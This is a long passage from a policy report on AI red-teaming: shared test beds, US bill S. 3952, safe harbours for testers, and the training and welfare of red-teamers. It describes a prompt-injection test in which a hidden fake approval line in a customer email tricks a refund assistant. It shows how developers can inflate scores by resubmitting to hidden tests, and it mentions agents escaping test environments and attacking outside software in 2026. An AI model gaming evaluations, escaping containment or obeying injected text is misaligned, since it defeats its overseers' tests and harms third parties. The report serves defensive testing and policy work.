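NIST's face-recognition tests are the best precedent for a shared test bed. Developers send NIST their compiled software, and NIST runs all of it on the same private collection of photographs. It charges nothing and limits how often each developer can submit. In December 2019 it published a comparison of 189 programs from 99 developers, using about 18 million photographs. No developer could have made that comparison alone, and few would have wanted to publish the results, which showed that many of the programs wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

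A shopping assistant is harder to test than a face-recognition program. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so NIST doesn't need a grader who might make mistakes. NIST can also give every program the same photographs, but a good red-teamer adapts to each model. A shared test bed could give every model the same scenarios and every team the same time and budget, but it would have to let the attacks differ.

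NIST can keep its photographs secret because it runs the software on its own machines. Testing a commercial model on a hidden scenario usually means sending the scenario to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, therefore keeps a "semi-private" set of puzzles for models on company servers and a separate private set for programs that it can run offline.

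### Developers may train on the tests

In 2024 Scale AI wrote a new set of school mathematics problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones, although the leading models showed little difference. Training on attacks is less clearly cheating, because teaching a model to resist them fixes a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether the fix is general or the model has only memorised a response.

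Hidden test prompts can help operators detect when memorised responses have inflated a model's score. The industry consortium MLCommons lets developers practise on half of the 24,000 prompts in its AILuminate safety benchmark and keeps the other half for official scores. If a model failed on 2 per cent of the practice prompts and 12 per cent of equally hard hidden ones, the practice score would overstate its resistance by 10 percentage points, probably because the model had memorised some responses. However, outsiders can't inspect the hidden prompts for mistakes, so the operator has to pay independent reviewers to do it.

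Even a hidden test reveals information through its scores. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden set of 1,000 attack attempts, and every version has a true attack success rate of 10 per cent. The standard error of each score is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. The developer can then advertise a rate of about 8.2 per cent without having improved the model.

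Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30 per cent. A shared facility can favour its largest users even if nobody plans it that way. Limiting submissions and publishing every score would prevent most of this, though developers would lose feedback they could use to improve their models.

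An operator can also rotate its scenarios. Replacing 50 of its 200 scenarios every three months would mean writing 200 a year, which would cost $1 million at $5,000 each. If the new scenarios are easier to resist, models will seem to have improved. Exam boards deal with this problem by reusing some questions each year. A test bed could do the same, but the reused scenarios would be the most likely to have leaked.

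### Who gets access

From 2004 the University of Southern California and the University of California, Berkeley, ran DETERLab, a network of isolated machines on which outside researchers could remotely test attacks and defences. NSF and the Department of Homeland Security paid for it, and thousands of students used it in their courses. In 2023 NSF gave $18 million for a successor, SPHERE. DETERLab is good evidence that a university can run a shared security test bed for many years and reach people who could never have built one.

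DETERLab is weaker evidence about AI test beds, because its users mostly studied software and networks that they could install themselves. A university team with free access to an AI test bed could install an open model, but attacks that work on open models may fail against the best-defended commercial ones, as they did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Public money for computing won't fix this. The operator also needs agreements that oblige developers to supply their models, including to their critics.

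### Dangerous tests and stolen attacks

A store of working attacks on AI models would be worth stealing. If ten organisations each have a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. Moving everything to one facility with the same defences would cut that to 2 per cent. This is a large gain if all ten had been holding the same attacks, since a thief needed to rob only one of them to get everything. If each held different attacks, the expected loss is unchanged, because a single theft would now take them all. The central store would also attract better thieves, so it has to be much better guarded than the stores it replaces.

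Even a security agency can lose such a store. The US National Security Agency wrote an attack called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers, many of them in British hospitals.

The July 2026 incident at UK AISI shows that specialist public facilities can also lose control of the agents they test. Sharing a test bed would let users split the cost of good containment and monitoring, but one mistake in it would affect everyone's tests, and a pause would stop them all.

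Operators can limit the damage with tiers of access. Anyone could use ordinary scenarios, vetted researchers could use sensitive ones, and only staff with security clearances could use the most dangerous. Vetting takes time and money, and small firms and foreign researchers are the most likely to give up. Also, hardly anyone can check results from the top tier.

Delayed disclosure gives developers time to repair a flaw before outsiders learn of it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. Such deadlines suit AI less well because some attacks have no known repair and many work on several companies' models. The operator would have to warn all the affected developers at once, and more people could then leak the attack. But without a deadline, a developer could keep a flaw secret indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to publish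 the type of attack and its success rate after 90 days, but withhold the attack's exact text until a repair exists.

### A long record, but a narrow one

NIST's long-running face-recognition tests have tracked progress and made it faster to study new problems. The best programs failed on 4 per cent of searches in 2014 and 0.2 per cent in 2018. When people began wearing masks in 2020, NIST drew masks on photographs it already had and reran 89 programs within months. A team starting from nothing would have taken much longer. With the masks added, the most accurate programs' failure rate rose from about 0.3 to about 5 per cent.

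A test bed could keep the scenarios, transcripts and grades from tests of a commercial AI model, but usually not the model itself. Later researchers could regrade the old answers but could not try a new attack once the developer had retired the model. Agreements with developers could require them to keep retired versions available to testers for several years.

A long-running test can also narrow researchers' attention to what it measures. In 2018 an academic study, *Gender Shades*, drew wide attention to commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph and make far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. NIST's large report on related failures in face recognition came almost two years later. Working outside NIST's test may have helped the academics choose a different question. NIST could then study the subject with far more data than they had.

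Red teams that use the same scenarios and attack programs tend to miss the same failures. To counter this, an operator could set aside a fifth of its time for tests that users propose, and fund a few teams that don't use the shared tools. Both measures would leave less money for standard comparisons.

### The test-bed programme in S. 3952

S. 3952, the U.S. Senate bill introduced in February 2026, would require NIST and the Energy Department, in coordination with NSF, to set up a joint test-bed programme within a year of the bill becoming law. NIST knows how to design measurements, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have powerful computers and staff with security clearances. The programme would have to use existing tools as far as practicable. The bill would also require the NIST centre to coordinate with allied countries on building test beds.

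Funding could be a problem, because NIST and NSF would have to reimburse the Energy Department for its computers, test beds and experts unless they got a waiver, and they could not spend the department's funds. The sections on test beds authorise no new money. NIST's AI testing centre has a budget of about $11 million, which would not pay for much time at a national laboratory.

The programme must give priority to security vulnerabilities, using classified test beds if necessary. The vulnerabilities listed are autonomous hacking, flaws in AI software, and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, energy or critical infrastructure. The programme must also consider how its tests apply to models trained on biological sequences, because most current red-teaming methods don't suit them. The list does not include less-used languages or the effects of talking to a chatbot for months, but the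 agencies can add them.

Where practicable, the agencies would develop automated, repeatable tests in versions that need high, medium and low amounts of computing. A low-compute version would help a small firm, but its results might differ from those of the other versions. UK AISI found that its cap on computing changed the ability it measured. The bill calls for research on reducing the computing that tests need, but not on how well a low-compute test predicts the result of a high-compute one, which would be worth adding.

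Developers of foundation models, and companies that sell agents and robots built on them, could volunteer their products for testing. Those that expect bad results could stay away, so the volunteers' average result would probably be better than the industry's.

The confidentiality rules are the weakest part. A company would decide which of the material it supplies is confidential, and only the company and NIST could then see it. Read literally, this excludes Energy Department staff, even though the department would run half the programme. The material would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The agencies could publish aggregated results without names, but there are so few leading developers that buyers would either learn very little from the figures or easily guess the names.

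The bill defines a test bed as equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", but outsiders can't replicate a test when its essential details are confidential. It is also unclear whether a test result counts as material that the company supplied. Congress could fix this by keeping trade secrets and unrepaired flaws confidential, while requiring the agencies to publish their methods and each system's results after a fixed delay.

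Within three years of the programme's start, the agencies would have to evaluate how well it had encouraged collaboration and the "integration and use" of AI. Neither measure covers how many serious flaws the test beds found, whether other teams could reproduce those flaws, or whether test results predicted what happened after release. A test bed that delayed a dangerous product might score badly on integration and use. A progress report would be due within a year of enactment, but the programme would not have to start until that same deadline, so there may be little progress to report.

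The programme would expire seven years after enactment. If it took the full year to start, it would run for six years, with the evaluation due by the halfway point. An end date forces Congress to decide whether the programme still deserves money, which is sensible when facilities go out of date. But the section on the programme doesn't specify who would keep its records afterwards.

### Where the bill stands

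S. 3952 has not left the Senate Commerce Committee. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists its last action as a star print (a corrected reprint) ordered on 19 March 2026. A bill with almost the same name, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, got further. According to FastDemocracy, the committee approved it and the Senate placed it on its calendar in December 2024, but it never passed. S. 3952 will lapse too unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

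Its ideas may survive in other bills. *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (U.S. House, 2026), dated 2 June, has three sections on test beds under nearly identical headings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would have NIST and the Energy Department build security test beds with private partners and hold a public hackathon.

Later in June the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for H.R. 9363, a bill on the NIST centre. It would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Republican Jay Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the level to $100 million, then withdrew it. The committee also unanimously approved a bill to establish the National AI Research Resource in law.

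The next Congress may want something stricter. Maria Cantwell, a cosponsor of S. 3952 and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, could return as its chair now that Democrats have won the Senate. In October she published a framework under which NIST would set enforceable standards and developers could not release covered models until an independent audit confirmed compliance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The framework contains no legislative text.

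Under such a law, developers could no longer avoid the tests by declining to volunteer. They would also have much more reason to train on the tests, so hidden and rotating scenarios would matter more than they do under S. 3952. Some members of both parties support action. Seven of the 26 founding members of a House group formed in November are Republicans, and its founders cited the summer's escapes from test environments (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

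### Who should run a shared test bed?

A standards body such as NIST has no product to sell and has plenty of experience publishing methods that competitors accept. Its weakness is that politicians control it. Officials at its AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' copy of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. NIST has still released a few assessments since June. The face-recognition tests suggest that a standards body can publish unwelcome results for many years, but those results didn't decide whether the country's most valuable companies could release their products.

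A security agency knows more about how hostile states attack, and can use secret intelligence to write scenarios. But it may want to exploit the flaws it finds. An agency that discovers how to make a rival country's AI agents leak their files has a reason not to tell the developer. EternalBlue illustrates both this conflict and the risk of theft. A security agency is therefore a good source of threat models for a test bed, but a poor choice to decide which findings to share with others.

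National laboratories are the obvious place for tests that involve nuclear or biological secrets. They already have the guards, computers and specialists, and duplicating them would be wasteful. The laboratories are poorly suited to testing shopping assistants, because their security rules would slow down outside users who don't need the protection.

A university consortium is likely to publish more, accept unusual proposals and train students as it works. DETERLab lasted because its funders kept renewing their support, but most research grants end much sooner. Open campuses make it hard for universities to guard valuable secrets, so a consortium should probably not hold unreleased models or working attacks on critical systems.

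A non-profit can hire quickly and doesn't have to answer to a minister, but it needs a funder. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test built by the non-profit Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch kept some problems back for independent checks but acknowledged it should have been more open about the arrangement. Government funding carries a different risk because it can stop. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE list, the world's main catalogue of software flaws, under a US government contract. In April 2025 that contract came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it.

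In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide to the committee's Democrats suggested dividing the work by subject. Tests of whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise, while an independent tester might be well placed to study whether agents deceive their operators or escape. The division makes sense, but the escapes of 2026 involved hacking, and testing for such escapes safely now requires security close to a laboratory's.

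The best arrangement is probably several operators using one published set of methods. NIST could maintain the methods, the laboratories could handle secret material, and universities or non-profits could run everything else under contracts of at least five years. Those contracts should guarantee the operator's right to publish, since a funder could otherwise stop any of these bodies from publishing. Several sites cost more to run than one, but a political dispute or a security failure would be less likely to stop all testing at once.

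### Testing without the developer's permission

A voluntary test bed covers only the systems that developers agree to submit. Outsiders can examine the rest by buying an ordinary account, but most companies' terms of service restrict attacks on their models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that companies often suspend accounts that submit harmful material. A suspended tester loses access to the evidence, and perhaps to a tool needed for other work.

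The legal risks are harder to judge. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and allows some victims to sue. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind companies or state prosecutors, and a later administration could withdraw it. The policy also may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice, because neither is a security flaw in the usual sense.

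In 2024, researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption to let them bypass technical locks when testing AI for bias and other harms. The office refused, concluding that their main obstacles, such as account bans, came from companies' control over their platforms and not from the copyright law it could adjust.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure. It also proposed that they promise not to suspend these testers' accounts, with universities or other independent bodies helping to decide who qualifies. The usual objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers, and a developer can't easily tell which of the two is asking for malicious code. Registering testers in advance would help, provided that the developer doesn't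 control the register and so can't exclude likely critics.

The House Science Committee has approved a bill, H.R. 9333, for a voluntary national system for reporting AI flaws and tracking them in a database. The bill's summary doesn't mention legal protection for the people who file the reports. Without that protection, testers who broke a company's terms to find a flaw would take a risk by reporting it. Congress could add protection at almost no public cost, and agencies could meanwhile require it from any developer that wants a government contract.

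Protection should have a limit, though, because a developer can waive its own right to sue but not other people's. If an outside tester's agent attacked a stranger's software project, as agents did in UK AISI's test, that stranger should still be able to seek compensation.

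## Who does AI red-teaming, and is there a shortage?

Better legal protection for outside testers would achieve little if too few people could do the work. Current testers range from salaried hackers to children at a conference, and they differ in what they know, what they earn and which systems they can access.

### The people who do the work

Large AI companies employ their own red-teamers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) reports that some only attack systems, while others test as one part of a job in legal compliance or user safety. In-house red-teamers have secure jobs, understand how the models work and can test products before release. But they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public.

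Companies too small for a permanent team can hire contractors, such as security firms or suppliers of data work. Faculty, one such contractor, warns in *Beyond manual red teaming* that two expert testers who start from the same question can soon be having very different conversations with a model, which makes their results hard to compare. Faculty was presenting its own automated system, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

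Government evaluators, such as those at UK AISI and the NIST centre, can attack some models before release or with the safeguards off, but only if the developer agrees. Their tests range from hacking to chemistry, and some require a security clearance.

Doctors, lawyers, chemists and other specialists often join a red team for a single project. OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, though most came from computer security or work on online abuse. Gillespie and colleagues write that companies may reward these specialists with prestige, job opportunities or free use of their models instead of money.

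Anthropic had several hundred crowd workers, people paid to do small online tasks, provoke a chatbot and judge its answers for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022). They had no special training. Some reused one template, asking for an insult for one group after another, because this let them finish more tasks and earn more. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute Data & Society, connects such shortcuts with low pay. The pay figure it cites is for related work. TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers earned about $2 an hour for labelling text to make ChatGPT safer.

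Volunteers work for prizes, out of curiosity or for the experience. Over 2,000 people attacked leading chatbots at the 2023 DEF CON event, which the organisers made easy enough for children to take part in. Other open calls are selective. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 outside testers, most of whom had applied through its website. Claude 3 Opus scored the applications from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. This is a cheap way to screen many applicants, though it may partly select people for writing good applications.

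### Missing skills and ignored findings

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 people, mostly in the second half of 2023, and observed three public red-teaming events. They conclude that testing draws on knowledge of how AI systems work, the field in which people will use the system, and the culture of its users. A doctor told them that good results on medical exam questions don't reflect the practice of medicine. A student at DEF CON found a failure by asking about her small home town in India. The model gave a vague answer, with no indication that it lacked information about the town.

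The interviewees disagreed about which knowledge matters most. One complained that big suppliers recruit people "off the street" with no training in testing. Another, an expert in auditing algorithms, thought ordinary people would be more representative than specialists, because anyone can use a chatbot. Both can be right, because state hackers and ordinary users will run into different failures.

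Consultants rarely learned what a developer had done with their findings. One heard only that the company might use his prompts to update its safety filters, and couldn't tell whether it had. Confidentiality agreements, which were meant to help developers share their work, further limited the exchange of information. Some contractors didn't tell a client about a safety problem because they feared the agreement would then stop them from discussing it publicly.

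Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China, including company staff, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Eleven described testing that began after the software was built, and four mentioned testing just before release. By that stage, a serious finding can delay the launch. One contractor's team paused the sensors that fed a weather-prediction system, and managers ordered the attacks to stop. Another contractor's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the team should let the defenders win.

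Roles were often unclear, and several interviewees both attacked systems and proposed the repairs. Interviewees said the testing was supposed to protect groups ranging from teenagers to the customers of one shopping site. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive words and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them, a task that has little in common with looking for unexpected failures.

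Ren and colleagues found some interviewees through earlier interviewees, and Chinese content rules shape much of the work they studied, so their counts are a poor guide to other countries. But testers in both studies had little influence over what happened to their findings, so hiring more testers won't help much where managers want the defenders to win.

### A public exercise with 457 entrants

In 2024 the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a public red-teaming exercise with NIST's ARIA programme. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enter, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, 2025). The online round took place in September and October. One test involved television plots, and entrants also tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice and a travel adviser give false information, such as a driving route from San Diego to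 Honolulu.

The organisers invited the 30 highest scorers to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, to attack systems from four developers. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 people attended over two days and found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. One finalist, a humanities scholar, writes in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that plain language could often get past the safeguards and that the skill involved is partly rhetorical.

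This is encouraging but weak evidence about untrained people. The organisers had invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and ethicists, so many entrants may have had relevant training. Only about 7 per cent of entrants reached the final. Outsiders also cannot check how many of the 139 findings were serious or duplicates, because the government never published the report. A participant confirms this in *unofficial publication* (2025), and The Decoder attributes the decision to political pressure. A future competition could also invite 30 randomly chosen entrants to the final, which would show how much the selection matters.

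NIST published a report on the wider pilot, which covered seven applications from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, 2025). Its totals combine red-teaming with scripted tests and ordinary use, so they don't show how often the attackers succeeded. Grading was hard. In 111 of 741 judgements, or 15 per cent, NIST's annotators couldn't decide whether an application had broken its rules, even though the scenarios were about television, meals and travel, which take far less expertise to grade than chemistry.

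People can also contribute knowledge from their own lives. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups spent up to 45 minutes each trying to make a chatbot produce harmful answers. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, and another 14 were ambiguous. The study had no comparison group, so it isn't clear how much their experience helped. The DEF CON results suggest that ordinary users find a different kind of problem. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the event's report, concluded that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm users' biases (ITPro Today, *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*).

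### Is there a shortage?

Economists say there is a shortage when employers can't fill jobs at the going rate of pay. The signs would be jobs that stay empty for months, pay that rises faster than in similar jobs, and tests that employers postpone because nobody is free to run them. Dependence on a few suppliers would be weaker evidence, since buyers may prefer them.

No public statistics appear to track vacancies or pay for AI red-teamers. Such figures would be hard to collect because many people test AI as part of a job with another title. Kennedy and colleagues state that the people who can run expert tests at scale work mainly for AI companies, but give no count. If they are right, universities and governments may struggle to recruit even if there are enough testers overall.

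The 2026 delays at UK AISI and OpenAI don't point to a shortage of testers, because what both organisations lacked was secure equipment.

There is better evidence that AI red-teaming depends on a few organisers. Humane Intelligence helped run all three of the large public exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe, including Singapore's, and several contributors to their paper work there. Gray Swan ran the big competitions on AI agents. A government that wanted such an event at short notice would have few experienced organisers to choose from.

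Many people are willing to attack AI systems, as the turnout for Gray Swan's competitions showed. But a few contestants wrote most of the widely reusable attacks, so excellent testers may still be scarce.

Some employers also don't seem to be competing for skilled testers. One red team in the study by Ren and colleagues consisted of four part-time interns, and another had six junior testers facing 17 senior engineers. Those employers may have been unable to find more skilled testers, but more likely they didn't want to pay for them. Budgets can also limit how often teams test. A safety specialist told Singh and colleagues that her team ran a full red-teaming exercise only for major releases, because of the cost and the delay.

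The case for a shortage is stronger for testers with rare combinations of skills. Suppose a country has 2,000 biologists who could judge whether instructions for growing a dangerous virus would work. If one in 20 can also test AI models well, one in four of those could get a security clearance, and one in five of that group would take the job, the country has five candidates. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a field with thousands of volunteers could still lack testers for a particular danger.

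A team can sometimes combine subject expertise with prompting skill when no single person has both. In Amazon's study of weapons planning, experts only judged the plans, so they didn't need to be good at prompting. But teams have problems too. An engineer working on a therapy chatbot told Ren and colleagues that the psychologists who advised his company didn't understand how generative AI works. The psychologists' standard questionnaires confused or annoyed users when a chatbot delivered them.

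An experiment could give the same biological red-teaming task to people who know both biology and AI red-teaming and to pairs of specialists who each know one. If the pairs found as much, funders would have less reason to look for people with both skills, because specialists in one field are easier to hire. Funders could also require grant holders to report how long their vacancies stay open, what pay they offer and why they postpone tests. Without such data, a general shortage is unproven, and a shortage of particular specialists is plausible but unmeasured.

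### Does automation reduce the demand for people?

Programs already do much of the search for prompt injections, so companies will probably need fewer people to write them by hand. Eleven of 15 testers told Ren and colleagues that they had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. Those interviews predate the much stronger systems of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what testers would choose now.

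Automation can also create work. If ten people each test a system for 40 hours and make ten attempts an hour, they produce 4,000 attempts and read the answers as they go. A program might make 400,000. If its grader flags 2 per cent, people have 8,000 outputs to check, which at three minutes each takes 400 hours, as long as the manual testing. Checking a random 500 would take 25 hours and show roughly how often the flags are wrong, but it would probably miss the most serious outputs. If the answers are about viruses or nerve agents, the checkers must be specialists, who may be the hardest people to hire.

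Someone must also decide what the program should look for. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, reports that English benchmarks missed harmful answers that a current open model gave to non-English prompts, and concludes that testing needs evaluators who work in different settings from the developers. This is a good reason to have such evaluators choose which harms to test for and check the results, but they don't necessarily have to write the attacks.

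Tools could instead make each tester more productive. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 working red-teamers reworked prompts unaided, then with automatic help based on categories of attack, and finally with a tool that rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of an invented character. Everyone followed the same order, so practice could explain part of any improvement. A study that varied the order and counted valid findings per hour would help employers better estimate how many testers they need.

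### Mental strain and protection

A shift from writing attacks to checking them would make red-teaming more like content moderation, where people review disturbing material all day. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that writing the attacks carries an extra risk because red-teamers, unlike moderators, help to create the material, for example by adopting the language of white supremacists. Interviews and press accounts describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among red-teamers.

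The evidence that playing the role adds to the harm is mostly indirect. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after researchers adjusted for their exposure to violence. Killing is very different from typing to a chatbot, and a closer comparison is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and they still reacted, though less strongly, when she communicated only by text. But the experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting harm.

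Direct measurements are few and limited. On a standard workload questionnaire, the 20 people in the stereotyping study rated effort at 8.4 on average, frustration at 5.75 and physical demand at 4.05. These scores show that the task was hard, but not that it injured anyone. Ganguli and colleagues surveyed workers who reviewed red-team conversations for Anthropic and found that they generally enjoyed the work. People who disliked it may have left before answering, and those who stayed may not have wanted to complain to the company paying them.

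Most of the companies Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. Some workers probably also bear more of the strain than others. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, after men found it distressing and some left. Her account covers only one workplace, but it illustrates how an employer can respond to harm by shifting it to other workers.

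Researchers have proposed many protections for testers. Ganguli and colleagues recommend that workers alternate between harmful and harmless tasks, and that employers pay for time instead of setting quotas. Paying for time might also improve the testing, because workers would have less reason to repeat one template. Pendse and colleagues suggest adapting practices from actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators. Schwartz and colleagues want protections in place before testers enrol. OpenAI recommends informed consent, fair pay and access to mental health support, though consent means less for an employee who can't refuse the work.

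No trial appears to have tested these measures on red-teamers. Several employers could together randomly assign 200 testers to either their usual schedule or one that alternates harmful and harmless tasks, then track their sleep and distress for three months. That would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, a fairly modest effect. The researchers would have to follow up anyone who quit, because the people the work harms most are likely to leave first.

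## How can more red-teamers be trained and kept?

The public competitions showed that many people can make a chatbot misbehave. Fewer people can work out why an attack succeeded, measure how often it works, and describe it so that someone else can repeat it. Training should concentrate on those skills, because individual attacks go out of date quickly and programs now write many of them.

### What a course should teach

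A trained red-teamer starts with a hypothesis that a test could disprove. For the furniture retailer's assistant, the hypothesis might be that the model treats text in a customer's email as an instruction from the retailer. If so, a refund request that contains a hidden line of fake approval should succeed more often than the same request without it. The tester sends each version 75 times and changes nothing else. If both succeed equally often, the hidden line isn't the cause, and the assistant may approve refunds too easily.

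A ten-week course, at ten hours a week, could teach this way of working. In the first two weeks, students would write threat models and hypotheses and, before trying each attack, predict how often it will work. They would spend the next three weeks attacking open models, first by hand and then with programs. In weeks six and seven, pairs of students would label the same 200 outputs, calculate how well they agree, and measure how often an automated grader is wrong. In week eight, they would swap reports and try to reproduce each other's findings without asking questions, which quickly exposes missing steps. Week nine would cover repairs and retesting.

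The exam in week ten would use an unfamiliar system with ten planted flaws. Students would earn marks for each flaw they document well enough for an examiner to reproduce. They would lose marks for false findings, since otherwise the best strategy would be to report every suspected flaw.

If the teaching cost $50,000 and each of 25 students used $200 of computing, the course would cost $2,200 per student. A small test bed like the retailer's would be enough for the exercises. Each student would also give up 100 hours, which for a doctor or a chemist would probably be worth more than $2,200.

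Some teaching material already exists. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) lists six courses that university researchers are developing with federal money, including one on the robustness of AI to adversarial manipulation. Lecturers can teach each one over ten weeks or as a mini-course. NSF and the NSA also paid academics to write a national outline of what students should learn about AI and security, finished in September 2024. It separates securing AI systems from using AI to secure other systems. None of the six course titles mentions grading or reporting, so a funder could pay for teaching material on those topics.

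### Routes into the work

A university degree is the slowest route. Texas A&M's *CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service*, for example, funds two years of a master's in cybersecurity or AI, or three years of a doctorate. A degree suits people who will develop new methods, but it takes too long to help a hospital that needs a tester within a year.

Retraining security professionals is probably the quickest way to get competent testers. They already know how to write a threat model, respect rules on what is off limits and report to a client. They would still need to learn to handle attacks that work only some of the time, measure a grader's errors and look for harms that involve no attacker. Four weeks of training might be enough, but that is a guess, which a funder should test before paying for a large programme.

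Subject experts need less training. A chemist who will work alongside a skilled prompter must know how to record an attempt and judge an answer against written criteria, but doesn't need to know how to program an attack. Paying the chemist $150 an hour for two days of training would cost $2,400, and a longer course would attract fewer chemists.

Competitions are better at finding skilled people than at training them, because most contestants learn whether each attack worked but get no advice. The U.S. Senate bill S. 3952 would direct Congress's auditors to study whether federal prize competitions are cost-effective and whether an ordinary grant or contract would have produced the same results. A red-teaming competition would be a good case to include.

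Apprentices learn by working beside an experienced tester, which is probably the best way to acquire judgement about what is worth pursuing. The number of supervisors limits how many apprentices can be trained this way. If supervising one apprentice takes a fifth of an experienced tester's time, a team of ten that takes on ten apprentices loses the work of two testers until the apprentices become useful. Small teams may refuse apprentices because of this loss, so a subsidy should pay for the supervisors' time as well as the apprentices' wages.

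Fellowships give people a few months of paid work with a mentor. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide. Fellows don't need a doctorate or machine learning experience, and some have come from cybersecurity. At those rates, each fellow costs about $127,000, including a stipend of about $67,000 but not the mentors' time. Granted AI, a site that tracks funding, gives the total only as more than $75,000.

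More than 40 per cent of Anthropic's first group of fellows later joined the company full-time. This is a good result for Anthropic, but it doesn't show how much the fellowship taught them, because the company selected both the fellows and the hires and may have picked people who would have done well anyway. Comparing the fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help show what difference the fellowship made.

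OpenAI's fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline*. OpenAI lists safety evaluation among its priorities and expects each fellow to produce substantial work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, ran a 12-week programme in San Francisco in summer 2026 that gave researchers time to redirect their work towards AI.

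The Federation of American Scientists received 3,700 applications for its 2026 AI safety fellowship (Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026)). These applicants should not be counted as would-be red-teamers, because the advertised terms do not require fellows to test AI systems. Fellows work about five hours a week for five months, receive $5,000 and must publish a policy memo (Federation of American Scientists' *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*). Some of the 2026 projects are about how governments evaluate models, and one memo from the 2025 group proposed continuous benchmarking, so the fellowship may produce advocates for better testing.

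| Programme | Length | Sponsor's spending per person | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps scholarship | Up to 3 years | Roughly $50,000–75,000 a year | 95.3% of graduates placed in approved jobs since 2001 |
| Anthropic fellowship | 4 months | About $127,000 | Over 40% of the first group joined Anthropic |
| Federation of American Scientists fellowship | 5 months, part-time | $5,000 stipend, plus travel and staff | Policy memos |
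| Gray Swan's 2025 competition | 1 month | About $86 in prizes | Over 62,000 successful attacks from almost 2,000 people |

None of these results measures whether someone became a better tester.

### Scholarships in return for service

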